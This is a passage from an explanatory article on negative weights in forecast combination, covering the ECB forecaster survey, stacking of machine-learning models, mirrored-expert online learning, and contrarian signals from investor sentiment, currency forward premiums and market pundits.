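| Each weight from 0 to 1 | Yes, but looser with more forecasts | Often |
| Both of the above | Yes, tighter | Often |
| Squared weights sum to one | Yes, tighter | No |

These worst-case limits don't determine which constraint will do best on a given set of forecasts. Zou and colleagues suggest trying the constraints and using the one that gives the shortest reliable prediction intervals.

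The last column matters for interpreting zeros, because a weight of exactly zero in a constrained regression often means that the unconstrained weight was negative. Zero is the right weight for the bakery's assistant, but Eli also gets zero, even though his forecasts could cut Dana's error variance by a fifth.

### A test on the European Central Bank's survey

The most thorough test of negative weights on economic forecasts uses the European Central Bank's Survey of Professional Forecasters. About 100 forecasters take part, though not all of them respond every quarter. Radchenko and colleagues used forecasts of euro-area inflation, economic growth and unemployment, one and two years ahead, from the end of 1999 to mid-2018. They kept only forecasters who had responded in at least 24 quarters and tested the combinations on 16 quarters, starting in the second quarter of 2014. Before each test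 forecast, they re-estimated the weights on all the earlier data.

The survey seems well suited to negative weights, because the actual value often fell outside the range of forecasts. For growth, this happened in 83% of quarters one year ahead and 81% two years ahead. The figures were 43% and 51% for inflation, and 37% and 43% for unemployment. In those quarters, no set of non-negative weights summing to one could have produced the actual value.

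The unrestricted weights were extreme, ranging from −9.3 to 11.1 for one-year inflation and from −30 to 25 for two-year growth. In every case at least 40% of the weights were negative. Gaps in the record made the estimates worse, because the researchers had to assume a covariance of zero for any two forecasters who had never answered in the same quarter.

The table gives the mean squared error of each method divided by that of the simple average, so numbers below one are improvements.

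| Method | Inflation, 1 year | Growth, 1 year | Unemployment, 1 year | Inflation, 2 years | Growth, 2 years | Unemployment, 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted weights | 8.96 | 0.87 | 1.07 | 3.81 | 5.34 | 4.63 |
| Negative weights set to zero afterwards | 1.02 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 1.03 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| Weights refitted with none below zero | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
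| Cap on absolute weights, chosen from past data | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Best fixed cap, chosen in hindsight | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.47 |

Unrestricted weights performed very badly in four of the six columns. The capped weights beat the simple average in all six, and the improvements for growth at both horizons and for one-year unemployment were statistically significant at the 1% level. To choose the cap, the researchers fitted weights on the first 80% to 95% of the earlier quarters and tested them on the rest.

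The third and fourth rows differ only in whether the fit allowed negative weights. Allowing them made almost no difference for inflation and one-year growth. Two-year growth improved slightly, and unemployment improved a lot, from 0.70 to 0.46 and from 0.98 to 0.87. Oddly, the largest gain came in unemployment, where the truth fell outside the range least often. Radchenko and colleagues think this is because the estimated weights there were less extreme, so restraining them did little harm.

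The last row shows how well the best cap, chosen in hindsight, would have done. Radchenko and colleagues conclude that choosing the cap from past data works almost as well as using the best fixed cap. This holds for inflation, but for unemployment the hindsight cap had about half the error of the cap chosen from past data at both horizons.

Sixteen quarters is a short test. Year-ahead forecasts made in consecutive quarters mostly cover the same months, so the one-year results rest on about four separate periods, and the two-year results on about two. Euro-area unemployment also fell almost continuously during the test, from above 11% to below 9%, and a method that happened to suit that recovery would do very well in this test. The researchers tried five methods and identified the capped one as the best using the same 16 quarters. Two of the others, which trimmed the weights after fitting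 them, did 16% worse than the simple average on one-year inflation even with a threshold chosen from past data, and a third did 24% worse.

The size of the gain also depends on the error measure. With absolute instead of squared errors, the improvement for one-year unemployment falls from 54% to 34%, which suggests that a few large misses account for much of the gain. Where they could, the researchers measured outcomes by the final revision of the official figures, which an aggregator at the time wouldn't have had. The test is good evidence that unrestricted weights are dangerous in a pool of this size, but much weaker evidence that small negative weights are better than none.

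### Dropping people instead of reversing them

In 2015 Budescu and Chen proposed scoring people by their contribution to the crowd. For each past question, the aggregator compares the error of the whole crowd's average with the error of the average without one person. Suppose three people forecast 104, 97 and 111, and the answer is 100. Their average is 104, with a squared error of 16. Without the third person the average is 100.5, with a squared error of 0.25, so the third person made the crowd worse. Without the second it is 107.5, with a squared error of 56.25, so the second person made the crowd better. Removing the first leaves the average unchanged. The aggregator averages each person's scores over many questions, drops everyone whose average score is negative, and weights the rest equally or in proportion to their scores.

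A forecaster whose contribution is negative can still have a positive optimal weight. If Eli's errors are uncorrelated with Dana's, the average of their forecasts has an error variance of 1.25, compared with 1.0 for Dana alone, so his contribution is negative. His optimal weight is still +0.2, because the average is worse only when it gives him too much weight. If the error correlation is 0.8, the average has a variance of 2.05 and his contribution is again negative, but his optimal weight is −0.33. Contribution weighting drops him in both cases and gets a variance of 1.0, where the optimal weight would get 0.8. However, it needs only one score per person instead of a covariance for every pair, and it can never give a forecast a weight of −9.

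Su, Guo and Zhang (2026), in *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts*, tested this method and several others on two datasets. The first contains forecasts of Walmart's daily sales by teams in a forecasting competition, with 21 days for fitting and 7 for testing. The second is the American Survey of Professional Forecasters from 2000 to 2025, covering growth, inflation and the change in unemployment. These are the changes in error (root mean squared, rescaled to be comparable across series) relative to the simple average:

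| Method | Sales, 5 teams | Sales, 20 teams | Sales, 50 teams | US growth | US unemployment | US inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, no sign constraint | +24% | +554% | +115% | +72% | +67% | +43% |
| Contribution weighting | +3% | −1% | −2% | +1% | +48% | +5% |
| One shared error correlation | +1% | −3% | −4% | 0% | 0% | +2% |
| Su and colleagues' method | −2% | −4% | −6% | −4% | −6% | −3% |

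The regression did worst with 20 teams, when it had about as many weights to estimate as days of data. It did best on one task, forecasting the change in unemployment a quarter ahead. Contribution weighting helped a little with larger groups of teams but did badly on unemployment, almost entirely because of its forecasts for the current quarter. Dropping forecasters is safer than giving them negative weights, but it can still leave the aggregate dependent on a few poorly chosen ones.

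The third method, which Soule and colleagues proposed in 2024, estimates each person's accuracy but assumes that every pair of people has the same error correlation. It still gives the less accurate contributors negative weights when that correlation is high enough. It did well on sales, where the same teams forecast every day, and about as well as the simple average in the survey, where people join and leave.

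Su and colleagues' own method reduces the weight of anyone whose current forecast is far from the others, while keeping the weights close to ones based on past accuracy. They require nonnegative weights because this is the usual practice for linear pools and because it keeps the combined forecast within the range of the individual ones, which makes it more stable and easier to interpret. Their proof that the method is as accurate as a simple average in very large crowds also depends on this constraint.

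The second reason is an advantage when the record is short, as it was in both tests, but a disadvantage when everyone misses in the same direction, as the European growth forecasters did in four quarters out of five. The third reason depends on the proof's assumption that the forecasts are independent draws around the right average. Under that assumption, everyone's errors have the same variance and the same correlation with everyone else's, so the best weights are equal and none is negative.

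## Stacking in machine learning

Su and colleagues had only 21 days of data to fit weights for as many as 50 forecasting teams. People who build prediction models, by contrast, can create a track record for each model by withholding part of their data, having the model predict that part and comparing the predictions with what happened. Stacking, which David Wolpert proposed in 1992, fits the weights to such predictions. Researchers have disagreed since the 1990s about whether to allow negative weights.

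### Fitting weights to held-out predictions

*Issues in Stacked Generalization* (Ting and Witten, 1999) describes the stacking procedure. Suppose an estate agent has records of 1,000 house sales and three models that predict prices.

1. Split the sales at random into ten groups of 100.
2. Train each model on nine of the groups and let it predict the prices in the tenth. Do this ten times, leaving out a different group each time. Every sale then has a prediction from each model, made without seeing that sale.
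3. Regress the actual prices on the three sets of predictions. The coefficients are the weights.
4. Retrain each model on all 1,000 sales, and use the weights to combine their predictions for new houses.

The second step keeps a model from earning weight by memorising the training data. A model that had stored all 1,000 prices would predict them perfectly, and a regression on those predictions would give it a weight of one and the others zero. Chen, Klusowski and Tan (2024), in *Error Reduction from Stacked Regressions*, note that when each model extends the previous one, fitting the weights to the training data always puts all the weight on the most complex model.

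The fourth step introduces a small mismatch because the agent takes weights from models trained on 900 sales and applies them to models trained on 1,000. The mismatch matters mainly when the models are nearly the same, because their weights are then as unstable as those of similar economic forecasters.

### Two models that are almost the same

Here are held-out predictions from two models for four houses, in thousands of dollars:

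| | House 1 | House 2 | House 3 | House 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 200 | 300 | 400 | 250 |
| Model B | 202 | 299 | 401 | 248 |
| Actual price | 196 | 302 | 398 | 254 |

The models' predictions never differ by more than 2, but B's errors are always 1.5 times A's. The regression therefore gives A a weight of 3 and B a weight of −2, and this combination predicts all four prices exactly. If the weights can't be negative, A gets 1 and B gets 0.

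Now a house goes on sale in a neighborhood with few past sales. A predicts 300, B predicts 330, and the house sells for 305. The signed weights give 3 × 300 − 2 × 330 = 240, which is below A's prediction by 60, twice the gap between A and B.

| Weights on A and B | Sum of squared errors, first four houses | Prediction for the new house (actual price 305) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 62.5 | 315 |
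| 1 and 0 | 40 | 300 |
| 1.5 and −0.5 | 22.5 | 285 |
| 3 and −2 | 0 | 240 |

Compared with A alone, the weights of 3 and −2 reduce the squared error by 10 on each ordinary house but increase it by 4,200 on the new one. It would take 420 ordinary houses to offset that increase.

If the new house's sale had been in the record, B's weight would have been +0.14 instead of −2, with the weights still summing to one. How well stacking works depends on how closely the held-out cases resemble the cases to come. *Magging* (2014), which presents a method for data that vary from group to group, questions whether stacking should count every observation equally when it measures the fit. If it does, a few hundred ordinary houses can easily outweigh the one unusual house that shows how the weights perform when the models disagree.

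### Breiman's trees and regressions

The statistician Leo Breiman turned Wolpert's idea into a regression in 1996 and tested it on models almost as alike as A and B. One set came from a decision tree, which sorts cases into groups by a series of yes-or-no questions and predicts the average of each group. Breiman grew a large tree and pruned it step by step to get 50 trees, each contained in the one before. The other set was 40 linear regressions, made by dropping one variable at a time.

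According to Chen and colleagues, weights fitted without constraints often overfit, meaning that they fit chance patterns in the past data. Breiman first tried limiting the sum of the squared weights, then settled on non-negative weights because they seemed to perform best. The stacked prediction appeared to almost always have a lower error than the single model that did best in cross-validation (the procedure in steps 1 and 2), though he noted that "a general proof is not yet in place".

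He didn't require the weights to sum to one, but leaving out that constraint made little difference. In Klusowski's slides on *Error Reduction from Stacked Regressions*, the weights sum to 0.96 for the trees and to between 0.7 and 0.9 for the linear models.

Breiman's explanation was that non-negative weights that sum to one are "interpolating", meaning the combination can't leave the range of the individual predictions. The constraint would have kept the prediction for the new house between 300 and 330. This explains why such a combination is never disastrous when the models are decent, but not why it should be the best available. Interpolation can't eliminate the error when every contributor misses in the same direction, as the European growth forecasters often did.

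The assumption that the truth lies between the predictions seems better for pruned trees. The smallest tree predicts something close to the average price of all houses, and the largest predicts the average price of a handful of similar ones. The truth will often lie between the two, because the smallest tree ignores most of what distinguishes a house and the largest relies too heavily on a few sales.

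### Why classification looked different

Ting and Witten tested whether the constraint also matters for classification, where the model picks a category. They stacked a decision tree, a naive Bayes classifier (which treats each feature as separate evidence) and a nearest-neighbor method (which looks up the most similar past cases). They used ten datasets, two of them artificial, with between 200 and 20,000 training cases each. Each model gave a probability for every category. For each category, a separate regression combined the three models' probabilities into a score, and the category with the highest score won.

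They fitted the regressions in three ways: with no constraints, without a constant term, and without a constant term but with non-negative weights. On nine of the ten datasets, the three error rates were within 0.1 percentage points of one another. On the tenth, which had 368 cases, the version with non-negative weights was wrong 15.2% of the time and the other two 15.8%, a difference well within the noise for a dataset that small.

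The weights themselves were not alike at all. These are the ones for the fourth category of an artificial dataset:

| | Constant | Decision tree | Naive Bayes | Nearest neighbor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 0.04 | −0.33 | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| Non-negative | none | 0 | 0.13 | 0.65 |

Suppose the models give this category probabilities of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. Its score is 0.69 with either set of weights. If the tree's probability drops to 0.1, the unconstrained score rises to 0.88 and the constrained score stays at 0.69. The category probably wins in both cases, since the other two models still give it high probabilities. An error rate counts only wrong winners, so it doesn't reflect this difference in scores, but the squared error in Breiman's regressions would.

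Ting and Witten don't say why their result differs from Breiman's, but the scoring and the bounds on probabilities are probably part of the reason. Because a probability can't exceed 1, the most negative weight they report for this dataset, −0.42, can lower a score by at most 0.42, whereas two price predictions can differ by any amount. Ting and Witten also combined three quite different methods, while Breiman combined 40 or 50 versions of one.

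The non-negativity constraint can matter in classification too. Ting and Witten mention that LeBlanc and Tibshirani (1993) stacked two classifiers on an artificial dataset and got better results with non-negative weights. Ting and Witten still recommend the constraint because non-negative weights are easier to interpret. That is a weak reason here, since the tree's constrained weight of zero doesn't show that its unconstrained weight is −0.33.

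### A proof for nested models

Chen and colleagues first proved Breiman's observation for a special case in 2023, 27 years after he made it. The 2024 version of their theorem needs these conditions:

- Each outcome is an unknown function of the inputs plus normally distributed noise of known variance, and the error that counts is the error at those same inputs.
- Each model is a least-squares fit that contains the previous model and adds at least three parameters to it. The smallest model also has at least three.
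- The structure of the models doesn't depend on the outcomes. A tree that chooses its questions by looking at the outcomes breaks this condition, unless the analyst grows it on separate data.
- The weights are non-negative and minimise the training error plus a penalty for complexity. Breiman used cross-validation instead.

The stacked model then has a strictly lower expected error than the single model picked by a standard rule such as AIC or BIC, which also trade fit against the number of parameters. The advantage tends to be larger when the sample is small or the noise is strong.

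The gain comes almost entirely from shrinkage. Suppose the pool has one model, with 10 parameters, fitted to 100 observations whose noise has a variance of 1. Fitting pure noise would reduce the training error by 10/100 = 0.1 on average. If the model reduces the error by 0.5, about a fifth of that reduction probably comes from fitting noise, so with one natural setting of the penalty the method multiplies the model's predictions by 0.8. With several nested models, it shrinks the finer details more than the coarse ones. Shrinkage also explains why Breiman's weights summed to less than one.

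The theorem compares non-negative stacking with choosing one model, and does not establish whether signed weights would do better still. A weighted sum of nested models is the same as a weighted sum of layers, where each layer is what one model adds to the previous one. The factor on a layer is the total weight of all the models that contain it, so if no weight is negative, the factors cannot increase from the first layer to the last.

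That is a problem when a useful variable comes after a useless one. Suppose the first model predicts house prices from floor area, the second adds the house number, and the third adds the neighborhood. Sensible factors for the three layers might be 0.95, 0.05 and 0.9, which correspond to weights of 0.90, −0.85 and 0.90 on the three models. Subtracting the second model removes most of the house number's effect from the third.

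Chen and colleagues rely on the falling factors because these turn the fitting into a standard problem with an explicit solution. They mention that Peng (2023) lets each factor take any value in a fixed interval such as 0 to 1, which permits negative weights. But Peng compared the result with the best possible non-negative combination, not with a model selected from the data, so the two results don't show which approach is better. Klusowski lists stacking non-nested models as future work, and most forecasting pools consist of non-nested models.

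### Tools and competitions

Non-negative weights are now the usual choice in practice. Course notes for *MA8701 Advanced methods in statistical inference and learning* at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology describe non-negative least squares as the most popular way to fit a "super learner", a version of stacking from statistics. The *Ensembles Guide* for Endgame, a machine-learning toolkit, describes a super learner whose weights are non-negative and sum to one.

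The same toolkit includes hill climbing, which adds one model at a time, choosing whichever most improves the score on held-out data. It can choose the same model repeatedly. A model's weight is its share of the choices, so it can't be negative. A model chosen 30 times out of 100 gets a weight of 0.30, and a model never chosen gets zero.

Other versions of hill climbing can assign negative weights. *Hill Climbing*, a free Python package on PyPI, starts with the best model and tries different weights for the others in steps of 0.001. Its option for negative weights is off by default and, according to the documentation, takes longer and may lead to overfitting. An entrant in a prediction contest can also limit the search to small negative weights. In the house example, allowing weights no lower than −0.5 gives almost half of the available improvement on the first four houses and reduces the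 error on the new house from 65 to 20.

Hill climbing and stacking do win contests. NVIDIA's *The Kaggle Grandmasters Playbook* reports that its team's hill-climbing blend came first in a Kaggle contest to predict calorie expenditure. Deotte (2025) won another contest, on predicting how long people listen to podcasts, with a multi-layer stack of models. The stack's root mean squared error was 11.54 in cross-validation and 11.44 on the hidden test data, so there is no sign that it overfitted.

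Neither write-up measures what negative weights add, and no published competition result seems to either. The comparison would need only the same set of predictions, blended with and without negative weights and scored on the hidden data. The question is old. *Feature-Weighted Linear Stacking* (2009) combined models that predict people's preferences, using weights that varied with the features of each case and could be negative. It cites Breiman's advice and describes a test of non-negative weights as work in progress.

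Small negative weights, if they help at all, are likely to help in competitions, where entrants often have many thousands of held-out cases and the hidden data usually resemble them. NVIDIA's guide still advises checking for differences between training and test data, because models can do well in validation and then fail. Someone forecasting next year's economy has far fewer cases and can't make that check.

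### Mirrored experts

Stacking fits the weights once, on a record of past forecasts and outcomes, while an online method updates them after every outcome. Kivinen and Warmuth (1997), in *Exponentiated Gradient versus Gradient Descent for Linear Predictors*, study an online method that starts with equal positive weights and multiplies each one by a factor after each outcome. The factor is above one if a higher weight would have reduced the error and below one if it would have increased it. The method then rescales the weights so that they sum to one. Because the factors are always positive, no contributor ever gets a negative weight.

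To get around this, Kivinen and Warmuth pair every contributor with a copy that always forecasts the negative of the contributor's forecast. A contributor's net weight is their own weight minus the copy's.

Suppose Hal and Ida forecast whether a price will rise or fall, and each has a mirror that forecasts the opposite. All four start with a weight of 0.25. Hal forecasts +1 and Ida forecasts −1, so the pooled forecast is 0. The price rises by 1. With the learning rate that Kivinen and Warmuth recommend here, the method multiplies the weights of Hal and of Ida's mirror by 1.95, and the weights of Ida and of Hal's mirror by 0.51. After rescaling, the first two weights are 0.40 and the other two are 0.10. Hal's net weight is +0.29 and Ida's is −0.29, so if they make the same forecasts again, the pooled forecast will be +0.58.

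The method guarantees a limit on how much worse the pool can do than the best fixed weights chosen in hindsight. The limit holds for any sequence of outcomes, even one that an opponent chose. For N contributors, it depends on the natural logarithm of N without mirrors and of 2N with them. Adding mirrors raises the logarithm from 2.30 to 3.00 for 10 contributors, and from 6.91 to 7.60 for 1,000. Because doubling the number of experts always adds 0.69, mirrors loosen the limit only slightly in a large pool.

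Allowing larger weights weakens the guarantee much more. The aggregator has to set a budget U in advance for the sum of the absolute weights, and the guaranteed limit on total squared error grows with the square of U. The table shows this limit over all rounds for 10 contributors whose forecasts lie between −1 and 1, assuming that some fixed set of weights within the budget would have made no errors.

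| Weights the pool can match | Budget U | Limit on total squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Non-negative, summing to one, no mirrors | 1 | 4.6 |
| Signed, such as −1 on one contributor | 1 | 6.0 |
| Signed, such as 4/3 and −1/3 | 5/3 | 16.6 |
| Signed, such as 3 and −2 | 5 | 150 |

In the worst case, therefore, reversing one contributor does little harm, while giving two similar contributors weights of opposite sign does a lot. A real pool may do much better.

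Mirrors can also widen the range of the forecasts, and the guarantee depends on the square of that range. If a bakery's forecasts run from 60 to 80 loaves, their mirrors run from −80 to −60, and the range grows from 20 to 160. Subtracting 70 from every forecast and from sales avoids this, because the forecasts and their mirrors then all lie between −10 and 10.

Plain gradient descent can reach negative weights without mirrors because it adds to and subtracts from the weights instead of multiplying them. Kivinen and Warmuth compare its guarantee with the mirrored method's for a pool in which only a few contributors matter. If 3 of 1,000 contributors should each have a weight of one, the rest should have zero, and all forecasts are +1 or −1, the limit is 3,000 for gradient descent and about 137 for the mirrored method. Gradient descent has the better guarantee when nearly all contributors matter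 and only a few make large forecasts on any one question.

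## Contrarian indicators in financial markets

Mirrored experts allow a pool to assign a negative weight without any theory of why a contributor is wrong, but in financial markets there is such a theory. Investors' opinions affect prices, and people who buy when optimism has pushed prices too high earn low returns afterwards. Some investors therefore use measures of opinion as contrarian indicators and treat widespread optimism as a warning.

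### Why optimism can predict low returns

Suppose a share will certainly pay $110 in a year and nothing after that. At a price of $100, it returns 10%. If enthusiastic buyers bid the price up to $105, the return falls to 4.8%, and if pessimistic sellers push it down to $95, the return rises to 15.8%. Their opinions change the return even if they know nothing about the company, just as the traffic forecasts changed the traffic.

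Better-informed traders could sell the share at $105 until the price came back down. But selling borrowed shares costs money, and the enthusiasts might push the price to $115 before they give up. This risk, which De Long and colleagues analysed in 1990, is one reason a wrong price can last for a long time.

For the same reason, optimism can predict high returns at first. Suppose enthusiasm lifts another share, worth $100, to $103 this month and $105 next month, before it sinks back to $100 over two years. From $103, the share gains 1.9% over the next month but loses 2.9% over the two years. *Composite Survey Sentiment as a Predictor of Future Market Returns* (Rakovská, 2020) reviews theories of both effects. People may react too slowly to good news, and informed traders may buy alongside the enthusiasts for a while, but the price eventually corrects. The same contributor can therefore deserve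 a positive weight in a forecast for next month and a negative one in a forecast for the next two years.

### What a negative slope means

Researchers usually test for this with a regression:

return over the next k weeks = α + β × sentiment + control variables + error

The controls are variables such as interest rates, which may themselves predict returns. If β is negative, returns tend to be lower after optimism, but not necessarily negative.

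Every week, the American Association of Individual Investors (AAII) asks its members whether stocks will go up, go down or stay about the same over the next six months. A common measure of sentiment is the share of "up" answers minus the share of "down" answers, which averaged 0.10 between 1987 and 2008, with a standard deviation of 0.19. For the first seven of those years, *Market Response to Investor Sentiment* (Hengelbrock, Theissen and Westheide, 2009) estimated a β of −0.14 for returns over 26 weeks. The expected return was therefore 2.6 percentage points lower when the spread was one standard deviation above average. If stocks normally return about 4% in six months, the expected return is still 1.4%. It reaches zero only when optimists outnumber pessimists by nearly 40 percentage points.

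The most widely used measure of sentiment, published in 2006, uses no survey answers and combines six market statistics, including trading volume, the number of companies going public and the first-day gains on their shares. Its creators, Baker and Wurgler, found that sentiment had the strongest effects on later returns among companies that are hard to value. After periods of low sentiment, the smallest tenth of companies returned 2.37% a month on average, compared with 0.92% for the largest tenth. After high sentiment, the smallest companies had no such advantage.

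For the market as a whole, the index is a much weaker predictor. LeCompte's *Survey of Research on Investor Sentiment Metrics* summarises a 2017 review by Guofu Zhou in which the index explained 0.3% of the variation in monthly American returns from 1965 to 2016. The AAII survey and two others explained between 0% and 0.7%.

Figures this small can still be valuable, as Campbell and Thompson showed in 2008. If an investor varies their holdings in line with a forecast, their average profit over cash rises by a proportion of roughly R²/S², where R² is the share of variation explained and S is the market's average monthly profit over cash divided by its standard deviation. With a typical S of 0.115, an R² of 0.003 raises the profit by about 23%, though with somewhat more risk. This assumes that the investor knows the slope and that it doesn't change, and neither has been true of sentiment.

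Greenwood and Shleifer (2014) studied investors' expectations of stock returns using six sources covering 1963 to 2011. The six measures moved together and were high when prices were high and had recently risen. They were also strongly negatively correlated with the returns predicted by standard statistical models, such as those based on the ratio of dividends to prices.

It isn't clear that all these measures capture the same thing. *Investor Sentiment Measures* (Qiu and Welch, 2004) found that consumer confidence was not well correlated with the closed-end fund discount, the gap between a fund's share price and the value of what it owns, although researchers had used both to measure sentiment. *Sentiment-Induced Misvaluation and Predictability in Financial Markets* (Kazemi, 2025) tested 14 indexes and found that the surveys predicted returns weakly or not at all. The Baker–Wurgler index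 predicted the market over 1998–2022 but not over 1965–2022. One of Kazemi's own indexes explained 64% of the variation in three-year returns over 1998–2022, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because the period contains only eight separate three-year stretches.

### One survey over 38 years

The AAII survey's record is long enough to show whether its relation to returns is stable. LeCompte, in *AAII Investor Sentiment as a Stock Market Indicator*, compared the weekly spread with the return on the S&P 500 over the following 26 weeks. From July 1987 to July 2025 the correlation was −0.11, so the spread explained about 1% of the variation in returns. The correlation was −0.22 in the first half of the period and −0.01 in the second. An aggregator who fitted one weight to the whole record would get a negative weight whose magnitude was too small for the first half and too large for the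 second.

Hengelbrock and colleagues split the years from 1987 to 2008 into three parts and also studied Sentix, a weekly German survey. This table uses their slopes to show how many percentage points higher or lower returns were after a reading one standard deviation more optimistic:

| | Next 4 weeks | Next 13 weeks | Next 26 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAII, 1987–1994 | −0.8 | −1.7 | −2.6 |
| AAII, 1994–2001 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −1.6 |
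| AAII, 2001–2008 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.1 |
| Sentix, 2001–2008 | +1.3 | +1.7 | −0.2 |

All three effects in the first row are statistically significant at the 5% level, but in the second row only the four-week effect is. In the last two rows, the four-week effects are significant only at the 10% level, and the others aren't significant.

Hengelbrock and colleagues attribute the difference between the German and American survey results mainly to the period, not the country, because the American slopes were also positive at the shorter horizons in the same years. Professional investors made up about a quarter of the German respondents, and optimism among both professionals and amateurs preceded higher returns over the next few weeks. This fits poorly with the common idea that amateurs' opinions are the ones to reverse.

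Nobody knows why the American survey changed, but one possible cause is its move to the internet. Members voted by post until 2000, which delayed their answers by several days. The move removed that delay and may have changed who answered. An aggregator should be wary of keeping an old weight after a change like this, since the survey is in some ways a new contributor.

### When the sign depends on the horizon

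In China, investor sentiment predicted returns with a positive sign at first and a negative one later. Han and Li (2015), in *Can Investor Sentiment Be a Momentum Time-Series Predictor?*, built a sentiment index from market data for 1997–2013. When the index was one standard deviation higher, the next month's return was 1.5 percentage points higher. High sentiment continued to predict higher returns within the first year, but lower returns two to five years ahead.

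Han and Li expected a short-run positive effect in China because individual investors made 82% of the trades by value on the Shanghai exchange in 2013, and short selling, the usual way for informed traders to bet against an inflated price, was severely restricted. Rakovská found a partly similar pattern in Germany between 2005 and 2019. Optimism across several surveys predicted lower returns 6 to 12 months ahead but had no significant effect over one to three months.

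Han and Li also show that ordinary regression tends to make sentiment look more contrarian than it is. To see why, suppose that the market goes up or down by 1 point each year on the toss of a coin, and that sentiment starts at 0 and rises or falls with the market. Nothing can predict the coin. Now fit a line to two years of data, using the sentiment at the start of each year and that year's return:

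| Market | First year (sentiment, return) | Second year (sentiment, return) | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up, up | 0, +1 | +1, +1 | 0 |
| Up, down | 0, +1 | +1, −1 | −2 |
| Down, up | 0, −1 | −1, +1 | −2 |
| Down, down | 0, −1 | −1, −1 | 0 |

The four cases are equally likely, so the average slope is −1, even though the true slope is zero. The bias shrinks as the record gets longer but remains a problem whenever sentiment changes slowly and rises with prices. Hengelbrock and colleagues used simulation to correct for it, which changed their largest AAII slope from −0.175 to −0.140.

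### The forward premium

Currency markets produced an even more famous negative slope. A forward rate is a price agreed today for exchanging currencies on a later date. If a euro costs $1.10 today and $1.12 for delivery in a year, the gap in practice comes from interest rates, which must be about two percentage points higher on dollars than on euros. Otherwise banks could make a riskless profit by borrowing one currency and lending the other. The gap nevertheless looks like a forecast that the euro will rise by about 2%.

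In 1984 Eugene Fama regressed the later change in exchange rates on the forward premium, the gap between the forward rate and the current rate. If the forward rate were an unbiased forecast, the slope would be 1. In 1990 Froot and Thaler averaged 75 published estimates of the slope and got −0.88. When the forward rate was above the current rate, the currency on average fell.

This slope implies a linear pool with a negative weight. If the constant is zero, the best forecast is today's rate minus 0.88 times the gap, so today's rate gets a weight of 1.88 and the forward rate gets −0.88. In the example, the forecast is 1.88 × 1.10 − 0.88 × 1.12 = $1.08.

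The forward rate is like Eli, whose good forecasts got a negative weight only because Dana's were available. On its own, it predicts the level of the exchange rate well, since it is always close to today's rate and exchange rates rarely move far in a few months. It seems to point the wrong way only when today's rate is also in the pool.

Selective publication may explain part of the −0.88. In *How puzzling is the forward premium puzzle?*, Zigraiova, Havranek and Novak (2020) collected 3,643 estimates from 91 articles. The average slope was −0.60 in regressions like Fama's, but the precise estimates were around zero or slightly positive. If researchers published everything, the imprecise estimates would scatter evenly around the precise ones. Many imprecise positive estimates seemed to be missing, which suggests that researchers preferred results that agreed with Fama's.

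After correcting for this and giving more weight to better data and methods, they estimated a slope of 0.31 for the currencies of developed economies and 0.98 for emerging ones. Both slopes would give the forward rate a positive weight. Some slopes remained negative, including −0.71 for the euro and −0.39 for the yen.

The slope has also changed sign over time. Bussière, Chinn and colleagues (2022), in *The New Fama Puzzle*, studied eight exchange rates against the dollar from 1999 to 2021, using interest-rate gaps in place of forward premiums:

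| Approximate period | Slopes for the eight currencies | Slope for the euro |
|---|---|---|
| 1999–2006 | −5.2 to −2.1 | −5.2 |
| 2006–2017 | +1.5 to +9.2 | +3.8 |
| After 2017 | −10.3 to +2.1 | −3.8 |

Suppose dollar interest rates are two percentage points higher than euro rates. The line fitted to the first period forecasts that the dollar will gain 3.6% against the euro over the next year, while the line fitted to the second period forecasts that it will lose 6%. An investor who learned the first relation from seven years of data would have made badly wrong forecasts for the next decade.

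The last period is much weaker evidence than the first two because it has only 32 monthly observations of year-long changes, which cover fewer than four separate years. Statistical tests also identified the break points only afterwards, and no one could have found them at the time.

A negative slope needn't mean that anyone was wrong, since investors may demand extra profit for holding a risky currency. But when Bussière and colleagues added the VIX, a common measure of market fear, the changes of sign remained. They also found that the exchange-rate changes professional forecasters expected in surveys were almost always positively related to interest gaps. The relation between the forecasters' errors and those gaps was mainly what changed between periods. So even a consistent group of contributors can go from deserving a negative weight to a positive one.

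### Market gurus

Pundits who publicly forecast the stock market seem like good candidates for reversal. The research site CXO Advisory has tracked 42 of them since 2022. By December 2, 2026, its *Guru Grades* (2026) covered 1,222 predictions, of which 42% were right. Someone who always predicted that stocks would rise would have been right 62% of the time.

Measured accuracy depends heavily on what counts as a correct forecast. *Guru Grades · Final report* gives CXO Advisory's fullest account of its grading rules, from an earlier project that graded 6,582 forecasts by 68 people. The graders compared each forecast with the S&P 500's return over the relevant period and counted a bullish forecast as correct only if that return beat the normal one, such as 4% over six months. A bullish six-month forecast was therefore wrong if stocks rose by 1%. By these rules, the gurus were correct 46.9% of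 the time.

For the newer predictions, CXO Advisory reports that a bullish call would have been right 62% of the time and a bearish call 23%. Both calls would have been wrong the remaining 15% or so of the time, probably because stocks rose by less than the normal amount. Reversing a wrong prediction therefore doesn't always make it right.

The gurus' mix of calls explains their overall accuracy. The 21 with enough predictions to get a grade made 1,046, of which 47% were bullish. The same mix of calls made on random dates would be right 0.47 × 62% + 0.53 × 23% = 41% of the time on average, which matches the gurus' actual accuracy. They were bearish too often while the market was rising, but as a group they don't seem to have been anti-predictive.

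Reversing all the forecasters' calls would have been right about 0.53 × 62% + 0.47 × 23% = 44% of the time, slightly better than following them but much worse than always being bullish. The investor Jeremy Grantham, for example, was right on 19% of 52 calls, none of them bullish. Reversing his calls means always expecting stocks to rise, which can be done without his forecasts.

A few records are harder to explain this way. Tom Lee was bullish in 93% of 74 calls. Random calls with the same mix would have been right about 59% of the time, but Lee was right only 43% of the time. However, Lee's shortfall is the most extreme of the 21, and many of the calls cover overlapping periods, so they are not 74 separate tests. Even 74 separate tests would be few for detecting a contributor who is slightly worse than chance.

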